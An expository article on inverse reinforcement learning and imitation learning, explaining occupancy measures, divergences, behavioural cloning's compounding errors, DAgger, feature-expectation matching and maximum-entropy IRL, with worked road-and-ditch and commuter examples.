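# Learning rewards from expert demonstrations and keeping reinforcement learning close to the expert's states

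## Demonstrations, rewards and the states a policy visits

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns how to act by trying actions and collecting a numerical score called the reward. For many tasks, nobody can write down a good reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses recordings of an expert doing the task to infer a reward function under which the recorded behaviour is good. Engineers can then train a program on the inferred reward. They can also train the program on some other reward and use the recordings to penalise it for drifting into situations that the expert avoids. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) lists predicting the behaviour of taxi drivers and planning footsteps for four-legged robots among the successes of IRL.

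Learning a reward from expert demonstrations and keeping a policy close to the expert's states both use the same measure of how much time a policy spends in each state.

### The Markov decision process

Most work in the field describes a task as a Markov decision process. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual definition, which starts with a set of states, each describing the situation at one moment, and a set of actions. Transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. A reward function r(s, a) assigns a number to each pair of state and action, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The model also assumes that the program can see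 the whole state. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, treats this as a simplification of a more general problem in which observations reveal only part of the world, as they do for a driver approaching a blind bend.

A policy π is a rule that gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. Running a policy produces a sequence of states and actions, and the return is the discounted sum of the rewards along the way:

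return = r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

The policy and the transitions can both be random, so reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as the same reward now. Chi and colleagues call 1/(1 − γ) the effective horizon, which is 100 steps here. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the return cannot exceed 100.

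A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and actions from an expert. The simplest way to use one is behavioural cloning, which uses supervised learning to fit a policy that predicts the expert's action from each recorded state. Behavioural cloning needs no reward. The first reason to infer one anyway is that rewards are hard to write.

### Why people struggle to write rewards

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use highway driving as their example. A driver keeps a safe distance from the car ahead, stays away from the curb and well clear of pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed, perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane, and avoids changing lanes too often. A reward function for driving needs a weight for each of these, which sets the exact trade-off between, for example, speed and following distance. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently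 but did not believe they could specify these weights with confidence. They add that a goal may be easy to state in English, such as maximising "personal happiness", but a programmer has to write that as a function of speeds, positions and distances. In practice, they report, engineers adjust the reward by hand until the behaviour looks right.

Bad reward weights can produce very bad behavior, as a driving simulator in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) shows. The simulator scores a car on a three-lane highway for speed, avoiding collisions and staying off the grass, all of which people want from a driver. The researchers built one driver to be optimal for each score alone. The driver built for speed went fast, but had 1.1 collisions and 10 off-road events per second. The driver built to avoid collisions had none, but drove slowly and left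 the road just as often. The driver built to stay on the road never left it, but drove slowly and hit other cars as often as the fast driver.

Abbeel and Ng used demonstrations because showing someone how to drive is much easier than choosing the weights of a reward function for driving. The most useful summary of a demonstrated behaviour is how much time it spends in each state.

### The occupancy measure

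The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted share of time that the policy spends in each pair of state and action. Following Chi and colleagues:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The sum runs over all time steps t = 0, 1, 2, …, and the probabilities come from running the policy from the usual starting states. The factor (1 − γ) makes the shares add up to 1, so the occupancy measure is a probability distribution. If every run had a 1 − γ chance of stopping at each step, the occupancy measure would be the distribution of the state and action at which the run stops. Syed and colleagues, like Ho and Ermon, leave the factor out, so their version counts discounted visits, which add up to 100 when γ = 0.99.

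A toy example makes the definition concrete. A car is either on the road or in a ditch, and it starts on the road. It has two actions, "keep lane" and "swerve". Keeping the lane leaves the car on the road; swerving puts it in the ditch, where it stays for ever whatever the driver does. Let the driver swerve with probability p at each step on the road. The car is still on the road at step t only if the driver has kept the lane t times running, which has probability (1 − p)ᵗ. The road's share of discounted time is therefore a geometric series:

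d(road) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ (1 − p)ᵗ = (1 − γ) / (1 − γ(1 − p))

With γ = 0.99 and an expert who swerves with probability 0.001, the denominator is 1 − 0.99 × 0.999 = 0.01099, and the share is 0.01 / 0.01099, or 91%. For a learner who swerves with probability 0.05, the denominator is 1 − 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.0595, and the share falls to 17%. We also assume that both choose "keep lane" once they are in the ditch, where the choice makes no difference.

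| Share of discounted time | Expert (p = 0.001) | Learner (p = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Road, keep lane | 90.9% | 16.0% |
| Road, swerve | 0.09% | 0.84% |
| Ditch | 9.0% | 83.2% |

A simple estimate roughly explains the learner's 17%. A driver who swerves one time in twenty lasts 20 steps on average, and the first 20 steps carry about 18% of the total discounted weight. Any comparison of occupancy measures also depends on the horizon, which the discount sets here. At γ = 0.9, the two drivers would spend 99% and 69% of discounted time on the road, because the far future, in which both are in the ditch, has little weight. At γ = 0.999, the shares would be 50% and 2%.

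### Return as an average over visited states

The occupancy measure earns its place through two facts. One is that it determines the return of a policy under every possible reward. To see this, write the expected return as a sum over time steps, and within each time step as a sum over pairs of state and action, each weighted by its probability. Then change the order of the two sums. The reward r(s, a) does not depend on t, so it comes out in front, and what remains is the occupancy measure:

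expected return = 1/(1 − γ) × Σ d(s, a) r(s, a)

A policy's expected return is the average reward over the states and actions it visits, multiplied by the constant 1/(1 − γ). If each step on the road earns 1 and each step in the ditch earns 0, the expert's expected return is 91 and the learner's is about 17. The expected return for any other reward can be calculated from the same table, without a new simulation.

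By the same identity, two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same expected return under every reward function. A learner that matches an expert's occupancy measure therefore matches the expert's expected return, even without knowing the expert's reward function.

The other fact concerns uniqueness. Syed and colleagues prove that each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one stationary policy, meaning a policy that looks only at the current state. Their proof starts from a bookkeeping rule, the Bellman flow constraints: the time spent in a state must equal the time that comes from starting there plus the discounted time that flows in from other states. For the road this reads d(road) = (1 − γ) + γ(1 − p) d(road), and solving it gives the formula above without any series. With a fixed policy, the rules for all pairs of state and action form a system of linear equations. Because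 γ is below 1, that system has only one solution, so a policy has one occupancy measure. In the other direction, division recovers the policy:

π(a | s) = d(s, a) / Σ d(s, a′), summing over all actions a′

Dividing the share of time the learner spends swerving on the road, 0.84%, by its total time on the road, 16.8%, recovers the swerve probability of 0.05. In a state that the policy never reaches, the division is zero by zero, so the occupancy measure doesn't determine what the policy would do there. Two drivers who never swerve have the same occupancy measure even if they would act differently in a ditch.

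Suppose a coin flip at the start of each trip decides whether the expert or the learner drives the whole way. The occupancy measure of this mixture is the average of the two drivers' occupancy measures, so the share of discounted time on the road is the average of 91% and 17%, or 54%. Syed and colleagues show that for any such mixture, some stationary policy achieves the same value. Here, the division above gives a policy that swerves with probability 0.0086. Averaging the two drivers' swerve probabilities would instead give 0.0255, and a driver with that probability spends only 28% of discounted time on the road. Because occupancy measures mix linearly and return is linear in them, finding the best policy becomes a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem that off-the-shelf software can solve when the states are few enough to list.

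### States alone, or states with actions

Summing the occupancy measure over actions gives the state distribution, d(s) = Σ d(s, a), which describes the states a policy visits but not the actions it takes there. The occupancy measure equals the state distribution times the policy's action probabilities, d(s, a) = d(s) π(a | s).

In the toy example, a driver who spins the steering wheel in the ditch and one who holds it straight have the same state distribution but different state-action occupancy measures. The state distribution determines the return if the reward depends only on the state, but not if the reward also penalises actions, for example for fuel use or tyre wear. State distributions still have a practical advantage, because a video of an expert may show where the car went but not what the driver did with the pedals.

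### Measuring the distance between two distributions

To say that a policy stays close to an expert, one needs a number for how far apart two distributions are. Two such measures recur in this field. For distributions P and Q over the same set of outcomes x, the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

and the chi-squared divergence is

χ²(P‖Q) = Σ (P(x) − Q(x))² / Q(x) = Σ P(x) ( P(x)/Q(x) − 1 )

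Both are zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise, and neither is symmetric. KL(learner‖expert) averages over the states the learner visits, so it is large when the learner goes where the expert seldom does. KL(expert‖learner) averages over the expert's states, so it is large when the learner neglects them. For the state distributions of the two drivers, the values are 1.57 and 1.34. The choice of direction matters more when a policy cannot match the expert exactly. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, recall the standard result that minimising KL(expert‖learner) tends to spread the learner over everything the expert does, while minimising KL(learner‖expert) tends to concentrate it on part of the expert's behaviour.

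KL and chi-squared divergence differ in how they treat states that are rare under Q. Both depend on the ratio P(x)/Q(x), but KL takes its logarithm. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) point out in *Correlated Proxies* that as this logarithm grows, the KL penalty rises linearly and the chi-squared penalty exponentially. In the ditch example, the learner's state distribution has a KL divergence of 1.57 and a chi-squared divergence of 6.7 from that of the expert with p = 0.001. If the expert swerves a hundred times less often, the ditch takes up 0.1% of the expert's discounted time instead of 9%. With the same learner, the KL divergence rises to 5.3 and the chi-squared divergence to about 700. If the expert never swerves, both are infinite, which is awkward for anyone working from a finite set of recordings, where many harmless states will also have a count of zero.

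### Actions, states and goals

People use "imitating the expert" for at least three different things: copying the expert's actions, visiting the expert's states, and sharing the expert's goal.

Behavioural cloning aims to choose the action the expert would choose in each state. Ghasemipour and colleagues write its objective as minimising the KL divergence between the expert's action probabilities and the learner's, averaged over the states the expert visits rather than those the learner visits. The two drivers keep their lane with probabilities of 0.999 and 0.95, a gap of about five percentage points, but their shares of time on the road differ by 74 points because small differences in action compound over a long run.

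Visiting the expert's states means matching the expert's state distribution, which constrains actions only through their effect on which states the policy visits. If the learner matches the state-action distribution exactly, this is equivalent to copying the expert, because by the uniqueness result the learner then has the expert's policy in every state the expert reaches. In practice, learners match only approximately, and the two aims then differ.

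Similar behaviour is weak evidence that two agents share a goal, meaning the same reward function. A driver who likes being on the road and a driver who fears a fine for leaving it may behave identically in recordings but differently on a private track where nobody issues fines. Abbeel and Ng say that their method may never recover the expert's reward, even though the policy it finds performs nearly as well as the expert by that reward. Their guarantee depends on matching the expert's discounted totals of features such as collisions and lane position.

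A learner can share the expert's goal without visiting the same states. Abbeel and Ng assume only that the expert is trying to maximise a reward, without necessarily succeeding. If the expert in the toy example wants to stay on the road, its occasional swerves are mistakes, and a learner with the same goal and better control would never enter the ditch. In their simulator, Syed and colleagues scored the fast driver under 10,000 random weightings of speed, collisions and grass, and it averaged 8.25. One of their algorithms used that driver's behaviour and the prior knowledge that all three weights were positive to derive a policy that did better by driving differently, averaging 9.83.

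## Why copying the expert's actions can lead to different states

Behavioural cloning trains a policy on the states in the expert's recordings, but the policy later acts in states that its own actions produce. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) uses the usual name for this mismatch, covariate shift. Small differences between the policy's actions and the expert's can lead to large differences in the states they visit, as with the two drivers in the road-and-ditch example. Researchers disagree about how fast these differences grow with the length of a task, and therefore about when cloning is enough.

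### The argument for quadratic growth

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that small errors compound, and derived a bound on the total loss that grows with the square of the task's length. They consider a task of T steps, each with a loss between 0 and 1. On the states the expert visits, the cloned policy chooses a different action from the expert with average probability ε. The training data contain no states off the expert's path, so they don't constrain what the policy does after a mistake. In the worst case, the policy never recovers and incurs a loss of 1 on every remaining step.

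A first mistake at step t can then cost up to T − t + 1. If mistakes are equally likely at every step, the expected extra cost is about T²ε/2. If they all come at the start, it approaches T²ε. Writing J for the expected total cost of a run, the general bound is

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

The bound cannot be improved in general. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. The paper's formula for the expected number of mistakes fits a task in which one wrong output makes all later ones wrong until a second error cancels it. With ε = 0.001 and 100 steps, the program makes 0.1 mistakes on average if it always receives the correct previous item, but 4.7 if it works from its own outputs. With 200 steps, the figures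 are 0.2 and 17.7.

### Asking the expert about the learner's states

One remedy is to measure the error rate on the states that the learner visits. If ε is the learner's error rate there, Ross and colleagues prove that

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

Here u is the largest extra loss from one wrong action when the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The proof uses runs in which the learner acts for the first t steps and the expert acts for the rest. Delaying the handover by one step adds at most u times the chance that the two disagree at that step, and T such delays turn an expert's run into a learner's run. If the expert can correct a mistake within a few steps, u is a small constant and the loss grows only linearly with T. If even the expert can't correct it, as in the ditch, u can be as large as T and the bound is quadratic again.

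Ross and colleagues introduced DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to train the learner on the states it reaches itself. The first round is ordinary cloning. In each later round, the current policy runs the task, the expert labels every state the policy reaches with the action the expert would take, and the algorithm adds these pairs to the data. It then trains a new policy on everything collected so far. The expert may also act in place of the policy some of the time in early rounds, because a poor first policy can waste time in states that a better one would never reach.

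DAgger's guarantee assumes that the training loss is bounded and strongly convex, so the loss has a single minimum. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to T, at least one policy's loss on the states it visits is within about 1/T of the lowest loss that any single policy in the class could achieve on all the states collected. This result assumes unlimited runs in each round. With only a few, the proof needs on the order of T² rounds. If no policy in the class can imitate the expert on all the collected states, some error remains.

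Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space. A human demonstrated the steering, and a linear controller learned to steer from small colour images. Cloning did not improve with more laps, because the human's laps were all similar and included few recoveries from mistakes. DAgger added about 1,000 labelled images per round, and after 15 rounds its controller never fell off the track. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped from further away and never demonstrated how to get free. DAgger's players learned to get free and covered about 3,000 units of stages that were 4,200 to 4,300 units long.

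Covariate shift matters less when a policy has little influence on its next input. In handwriting recognition, the program's previous guess is only a small part of its next input, and DAgger's gain over cloning was smaller. The program recognized 83.6% of characters correctly with cloning and 85.5% with DAgger.

### When cloning's loss does not grow with the horizon

DAgger needs an expert who can label states on request, which may be expensive or impossible. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) argues that cloning with the log loss does better than the quadratic bound suggests. This loss, already used to train language models, adds up ln(1/π(a | s)) over all recorded steps, so minimising it selects the policy that makes the recordings most probable.

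Instead of a per-step error rate, Foster and colleagues consider the chance that the learner and a deterministic expert, one that always takes the same action in the same state, disagree at any point in a run. Until the first disagreement, both visit the same states. The chance is therefore the same whether one measures it on the expert's runs or the learner's, and covariate shift drops out of the calculation. The loss is at most this chance times R, the largest total reward that a run can earn. The quadratic argument allows the chance to be as high as Tε, whereas minimising the log loss limits it directly. With probability at least 1 − δ,

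loss ≤ 8R ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

where n is the number of demonstrations and |Π| the number of policies from which the learner chooses. T does not appear. With a million candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the loss is at most 14% of R, whether the task takes 100 steps or 10,000.

The theorem assumes that one of the candidate policies is the expert's own. If every step can earn a reward of 1, R equals T and the total loss may grow linearly with T. If the learner also fits a separate policy for each time step, ln|Π| grows with T and the growth in loss becomes quadratic again. Most practical systems avoid this by using one network for all steps. If the expert acts at random, the error shrinks only as 1/√n, so the number of demonstrations needed to keep the total loss below a fixed amount can grow as T² when every step can earn a reward.

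Querying the expert does not remove these limits in general. Foster and colleagues construct a task with two states and two actions in which every algorithm, even one that queries the expert, loses at least a constant times T/n. They also construct cases where querying helps a great deal. In one, the expert's first action follows a very complicated rule, but the second action can correct any mistake and is easy to learn. Cloning has to learn the complicated rule, while DAgger can skip it and learn the correction.

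In their experiments, the imitator had the same network architecture as the expert, so it could represent the expert's policy. Its normalised loss did not grow significantly with the horizon in Walker2d, a simulated walking figure, or in the Atari game Beamrider. It did grow when the task was to close brackets in the right order, where longer sequences also required a more complex expert network. The theorem may well not apply to the kart experiment, since a linear function of a small image probably cannot reproduce a human's steering.

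### Continuous actions

A continuous action, such as a steering angle, can be slightly wrong, unlike a choice between left and right. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows why this undermines both earlier analyses. A learner that estimates a smooth function from n exact samples can get within about 1/n of the right value everywhere, yet almost never match it exactly. If every inexact action counts as an error, ε is 1 however good the imitation is, and the bounds give no useful information.

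Small errors can grow exponentially even in a stable system, where the effect of any disturbance shrinks exponentially. Simchowitz and colleagues prove this for a family of tasks in which the system is stable both when left alone and when the expert controls it. The system and the expert are smooth and deterministic. The learner has n recordings of the expert but does not know the dynamics, and it must return a smooth policy that depends only on the current state, with any added noise distributed the same way in every state. Some learner can reach an average error of order εₙ on the expert's states, where εₙ shrinks as n grows. But for every learner of this kind, some task in the family gives an error of at least a constant times 1.05ᵀ εₙ when the policy runs for T steps, up to a ceiling set by how smooth the policy is. The factor 1.05ᵀ is about 130 at 100 steps and 17,000 at 200.

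The proof uses two systems that look identical in the recordings because the expert never strays in one particular direction. Any learner that copies the recorded responses must still choose a number a, its response to a deviation in that direction. In one version of the construction, the deviation is multiplied at each step by 1.4 + a in the first system and by −0.9 + a in the second. It shrinks only if the multiplier is between −1 and 1, and the two multipliers are always 2.3 apart, so no a works for both systems. The best compromise, a = −0.25, makes deviations grow in size by 15% per step in either system.

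In simulations of the hard case, a cloned policy's error when it was run rose during training, even as its error on held-out expert data fell. Random actions did better than any of the learned policies. This is a worst case, and the error did not grow this way in Walker2d, which also has continuous actions. But a low error on held-out demonstrations is not enough to show that a policy will stay near the expert's states.

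Changing the data or the policy can keep the error from growing exponentially. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain cloning avoids exponential growth if the expert's states are spread widely enough around its path, for example because someone adds random noise to its controls. Their theorem requires smooth policies, an expert that stabilises the system, and a sufficiently small training error. Another option is action chunking, in which the policy picks several actions at once and carries them out without observing the state in between. This avoided exponential growth in their simulations because the system settled by itself during each chunk. However, for systems that may be unstable without the expert, they construct high-dimensional tasks where the error of any method that uses only recordings can double at every step, up to a ceiling.

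### What interaction with the environment adds

The lower bounds of Simchowitz and colleagues also apply to IRL when the learner uses only recordings. Inferring a reward does not by itself stop errors from compounding, because the learner still has to find out which states its actions lead to. If it knows the dynamics, it can in principle rule out every policy that would make the system unstable. If it can practise in the environment, it can observe its own deviations, even without an expert to label them.

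Earlier theory suggested that IRL needs more demonstrations than cloning, despite its access to the environment. The guarantees for IRL improved only as 1/√n with the number of demonstrations n, and worsened with the square of the horizon. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a rate of 1/n for one common form of IRL, which looks for a reward under which the best policy, given a bonus for acting randomly, imitates the expert. Their theorem assumes a fixed horizon, a reward that is a weighted sum of d known features, and an n above some threshold. It also assumes that any change in the weights changes the resulting behaviour. The learner must be able to compute the best policy for each reward it considers, and it uses the environment to do this.

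Under these assumptions, the KL divergence between the expert's runs and the learner's runs exceeds the lowest value the chosen features allow by an amount that shrinks as 1/n. This holds even if the expert is not optimal for any reward of this form. If the expert is optimal for such a reward and the transitions are deterministic, the divergence itself shrinks as d/n. But cloning with the log loss achieves the same rate when the expert's policy has an equally simple form in d features. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour conclude that, computation aside, IRL is preferable when the reward is simple but the policy is hard to describe, and cloning is preferable in the opposite case. For example, a courier may care only about time and fuel, while the right turn at each junction depends on the whole map. The result is purely theoretical, so it does not show how much data IRL saves in practice.

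Language models are a useful test of this explanation, because they can learn little about their environment by interacting with it. The state is the text so far, and each action adds a token (a word or part of a word). Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that a model that cannot delete text has no obvious way to learn to recover from mistakes. For training on human preferences between answers, they prove that learning a reward and then optimising it gives the same policy as fitting the policy directly. The proof assumes exact optimisation and a one-to-one correspondence between the rewards and policies available to the learner.

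Methods that learn a reward and then train on the model's own answers usually do better in practice. Swamy and colleagues find most support for the explanation that judging an answer is often easier than writing one. If so, a simple reward is easier to learn from the data, and learning it limits the search to policies that are optimal for some simple reward. This is a hypothesis about real training, but it agrees with Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's comparison, in which a reward helps when it is simpler than the policy.

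### When matching states is worth the cost

Matching the expert's states usually requires running a partly trained policy many times, which is easy in a simulator but can be slow or dangerous on a road. Cloning is the better first choice when actions are discrete, demonstrations are plentiful, and a single network can represent the expert's policy. For continuous control, more varied demonstrations or action chunking may solve the problem with less effort, and DAgger is a good option if the expert can label new states.

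Matching the expert's states makes the most sense when the learner cannot copy the expert exactly but can practise safely. Such a learner will inevitably make some errors, and in driving, for example, cloning may penalise a wrong wiper setting as much as a wrong turn of the wheel. Comparing state distributions distinguishes the two errors, because only the turn changes where the car goes. Matching may also help when a simple reward explains complicated behaviour, or when the demonstrations are too narrow to show how to recover from a mistake and better ones are unavailable.

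## How a reward is inferred from expert trajectories

A reward fits a set of demonstrations if the expert's behaviour is good under it, but IRL methods define "good" differently. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) look for rewards under which the expert's policy is optimal. Abbeel and Ng require only that the learner do about as well as the expert. Maximum entropy IRL, which many later methods extend, selects the reward that makes the recorded behaviour most probable.

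### Rewards that make the expert optimal

In Ng and Russell's simplest case, the reward depends only on the state, and the learner knows the transition probabilities and the expert's whole policy. The value V(s) of a state is the expected return from following the expert's policy from that state. The expert is optimal if, in every state, no other action gives a higher expected value for the next state than the expert's action. Oh's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that the current state's reward does not affect this comparison because it is the same for every action.

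The values depend linearly on the rewards. Let R be the list of rewards, one for each state, and P_E the matrix of transition probabilities under the expert's actions. Then V = R + γP_E V, which gives V = (I − γP_E)⁻¹R. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the resulting condition for optimality, which in this notation is

(P_E − P_a)(I − γP_E)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a

This is one linear inequality for each state and alternative action. Suppose the expert in the road-and-ditch example never swerves. In the ditch, both actions have the same effect, so they don't constrain the reward. On the road, staying is worth R(road)/(1 − γ) and leaving is worth R(ditch)/(1 − γ), so the only condition is R(road) ≥ R(ditch). Rewards of 1 for the road and 0 for the ditch satisfy it, as do 1 and −1, and so does a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal.

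Ng and Russell narrow the choice with two rules of thumb. They prefer rewards under which the expert's action beats the next best one by a large margin, added up over all states. They also subtract a penalty, λ times the sum of the absolute rewards, which favours rewards that are zero in most states. The rewards need an upper limit, since doubling them would otherwise double the margin. A linear program can then find the best reward. In the ditch example, with γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, it maximises

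100 (R(road) − R(ditch)) − λ (|R(road)| + |R(ditch)|)

The inferred reward is 1 for the road and −1 for the ditch if λ is below 100, and zero for both if λ is above 100. The expert's behaviour is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the rule of thumb.

Cevher notes in *Theory and Methods for Reinforcement Learning* that the program needs a constraint for every pair of state and action, which requires too much computation for large tasks. When a task is large and only recordings of the expert are available, Ng and Russell write the reward as a weighted sum of features. They then alternate between finding weights under which the expert earns more reward than every policy found so far and training a new policy on the resulting reward. Abbeel and Ng developed this loop into a method with a guarantee.

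### Matching feature expectations

Abbeel and Ng assume that the true reward is R(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) is a list of k known features, each between 0 and 1, and w is a list of unknown weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. In driving, one feature might be 1 when the car is in the right lane and 0 otherwise. The feature expectations of a policy are its expected discounted totals of these features:

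μ(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ) ]

A policy's feature expectations μ(π) summarise the distribution of states it visits. Each entry is the average of one feature over that distribution, multiplied by 1/(1 − γ). If the reward is a sum of the features weighted by w, the policy's expected return is w·μ(π). The learner estimates the expert's feature expectations μ_E by averaging each feature's discounted total over the demonstrations, which need to show the states but not the actions.

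Suppose a policy's feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the expert's. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits a product of two lists by the product of their lengths,

|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

The last step holds because the length ‖w‖ is never more than the sum of the absolute weights, so the difference in expected return is at most ε for every reward in the class, including the unknown true one.

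To find such a policy, the algorithm starts from any policy and repeats three steps:

1. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin t.
2. Stop if t is at most ε.
3. Otherwise, compute the best policy for these weights and add it to the set.

In the max-margin version, step 1 is the same problem that a support vector machine, a standard classifier, solves to separate two groups of points. The projection version doesn't require solving this problem. It keeps a running point, which starts at the first policy's feature expectations, and sets its weights to μ_E minus this point. After each new policy, it draws a line from the running point to the new policy's feature expectations and moves the running point to the place on it closest to μ_E.

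In the road-and-ditch example, the algorithm needs only one round. Let one feature mark the road and the other the ditch. The expert, who swerves with probability 0.001, has feature expectations of (91, 9). The algorithm starts from a learner who swerves with probability 0.05 and has feature expectations of (17, 83). It uses the difference, (74, −74), as the reward weights, so the road is rewarded and the ditch penalised. The best policy for this reward never swerves and has feature expectations of (100, 0). The expert's feature expectations lie on the line between those of the two policies, so using the new policy on 89% of trips and the initial one on 11% matches them exactly and reduces the distance to zero.

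Abbeel and Ng offer two ways to obtain a final policy. The designer can inspect the policies and pick one, since at least one of them does as well as the expert to within ε under the true reward. In the example, that policy is the perfect driver if the true reward favours the road. Alternatively, the program can mix the policies to match the expert's averages, which also reproduces the effect of the expert's mistakes. Syed and colleagues showed that a single stationary policy can then replace the mixture.

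### How many rounds and demonstrations

Each round multiplies the distance to the expert by at most √(k / (k + (1 − γ)²ε²)), so the number of rounds is at most of order

n = O( k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) × ln( k / ((1 − γ)ε) ) )

With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner comes within ε of the expert's expected return if the number of demonstrations is at least

m = 2k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) × ln(2k/δ)

Neither formula depends on the number of states, and both are very conservative. With 64 features, γ = 0.99, δ = 0.05 and an allowed loss of 10 out of a largest possible return of 100, the second formula gives about 100,000 demonstrations, and the proof allows for about 56,000 rounds. In the driving experiment below, Abbeel and Ng used 30 rounds and one two-minute demonstration. If the true reward is not exactly a weighted sum of the features, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest gap between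 the two in any state.

The first experiment used grids of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 square regions with one feature each. About one region in ten carried a reward. The program chose one of four compass directions, but 30% of the time its action failed and it moved at random. IRL was compared with a program that repeated the expert's action in states it had seen and acted at random elsewhere, and with others that learned one rule for each region. IRL came close to the expert's return with a handful of demonstrations, far fewer than the copying programs needed. The programs with one rule per region never reached that level because their rules were too simple to express the expert's policy. The test suited IRL well because the true reward was exactly a weighted sum of the features, and the algorithm could compute the best policy for any weights from the known transition probabilities.

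### Five driving styles

The other experiment had no true reward. One of the two researchers drove on a simulated highway in five styles for two minutes each, always faster than the surrounding traffic. The features recorded the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane. After 30 rounds, Abbeel and Ng picked a policy for each style by inspection.

| Style | Time in collision, demonstrated | Time in collision, learned | Weight on collisions |
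|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid other cars | 0% | 0.01% | −0.077 |
| Nasty: hit other cars | 11.7% | 13.3% | +0.234 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0% | 0% | −0.106 |
| Off the road, returning to hit cars | 6.0% | 5.7% | +0.108 |
| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | +0.009 |

The learned policies resembled the demonstrations but did not match them exactly. For example, the nasty driver spent 47% of its time in the right lane, while its imitator spent 58%. The learned reward weights also fit the drivers' behavior. The weight on collisions was negative for the drivers who avoided them, positive for those who sought them, and near zero for the one who ignored other cars.

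However, the guarantee covers only the return, not the weights, which can be badly wrong, as the ditch example shows. If the algorithm starts from a driver who never swerves, at (100, 0), the expert's (91, 9) differs from it by (−9, 9), so the first weights penalise the road and reward the ditch. The best policy for these weights swerves at once and scores (1, 99). The expert again lies on the line between the two policies, so the algorithm stops. The only reward it has inferred favours the ditch, even though a mixture that uses the first policy 91% of the time and the second 9% has the same expected return as the expert under every reward in the class.

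### The maximum entropy model

Matching feature expectations also does not determine which policy to use, since both mixtures in the ditch example match the expert. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) consider all probability distributions over paths that match the expert's feature counts and choose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most spread out. It favours one path over another only as much as matching the feature counts requires.

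Let f(ζ) be the feature totals along a path ζ, and f_E their average over the demonstrations. The problem is to maximise −Σ P(ζ) ln P(ζ), subject to Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) = f_E and to the probabilities adding up to 1. Attach a multiplier θ to each feature constraint and set the derivative with respect to each P(ζ) to zero. This gives ln P(ζ) = θ·f(ζ) + constant, or

P(ζ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ)

where Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ·f(ζ)) over all paths. The multipliers act as reward weights, which is one case of a more general duality between rewards and visit counts. Two paths with the same total reward are equally probable, and one extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as probable. An expert who sometimes takes a worse path therefore doesn't contradict the model.

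The weights that satisfy the constraints also make the demonstrations most probable. The average log-probability of a demonstration is θ·f_E − ln Z(θ), and the derivative of ln Z(θ) is the model's own expected feature count, so

gradient = f_E − Σ P(ζ) f(ζ)

The gradient is the expert's feature counts minus the learner's. If the expert collects more of a feature than the learner, the weight of that feature goes up. At the optimum the counts are equal, and Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee applies. When transitions are deterministic, the problem is convex, so following the gradient cannot lead to a solution that is only locally best.

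### One gradient step by hand

Suppose commuters can choose between a main road, which takes 20 minutes and has 2 turns, and back streets, which take 16 minutes and have 6 turns. In the recordings, 80% take the main road. The features are minutes and turns, and both weights start at zero, so the model gives each route a probability of 50%.

| | Minutes | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| Expert average | 19.2 | 2.8 |
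| Learner average | 18.0 | 4.0 |
| Gradient | +1.2 | −1.2 |

With a step size of 0.1, the new weights are 0.12 per minute and −0.12 per turn. The main road now has a total reward of 2.16 and the back streets 1.20. The model's probability for the main road rises to 1/(1 + e^(−0.96)), or 72%. Further steps bring it to 80%, where the weights are about 0.17 and −0.17.

The final model predicts the commuters' choices perfectly, but its positive weight on minutes implies that they enjoy long journeys. Weights of 0 and −0.35, or −1 and −1.35, would fit equally well, because the predicted choice between these two routes depends only on the difference between the weights. Recorded choices between routes with different durations but the same number of turns would show whether the weight on minutes is positive or negative.

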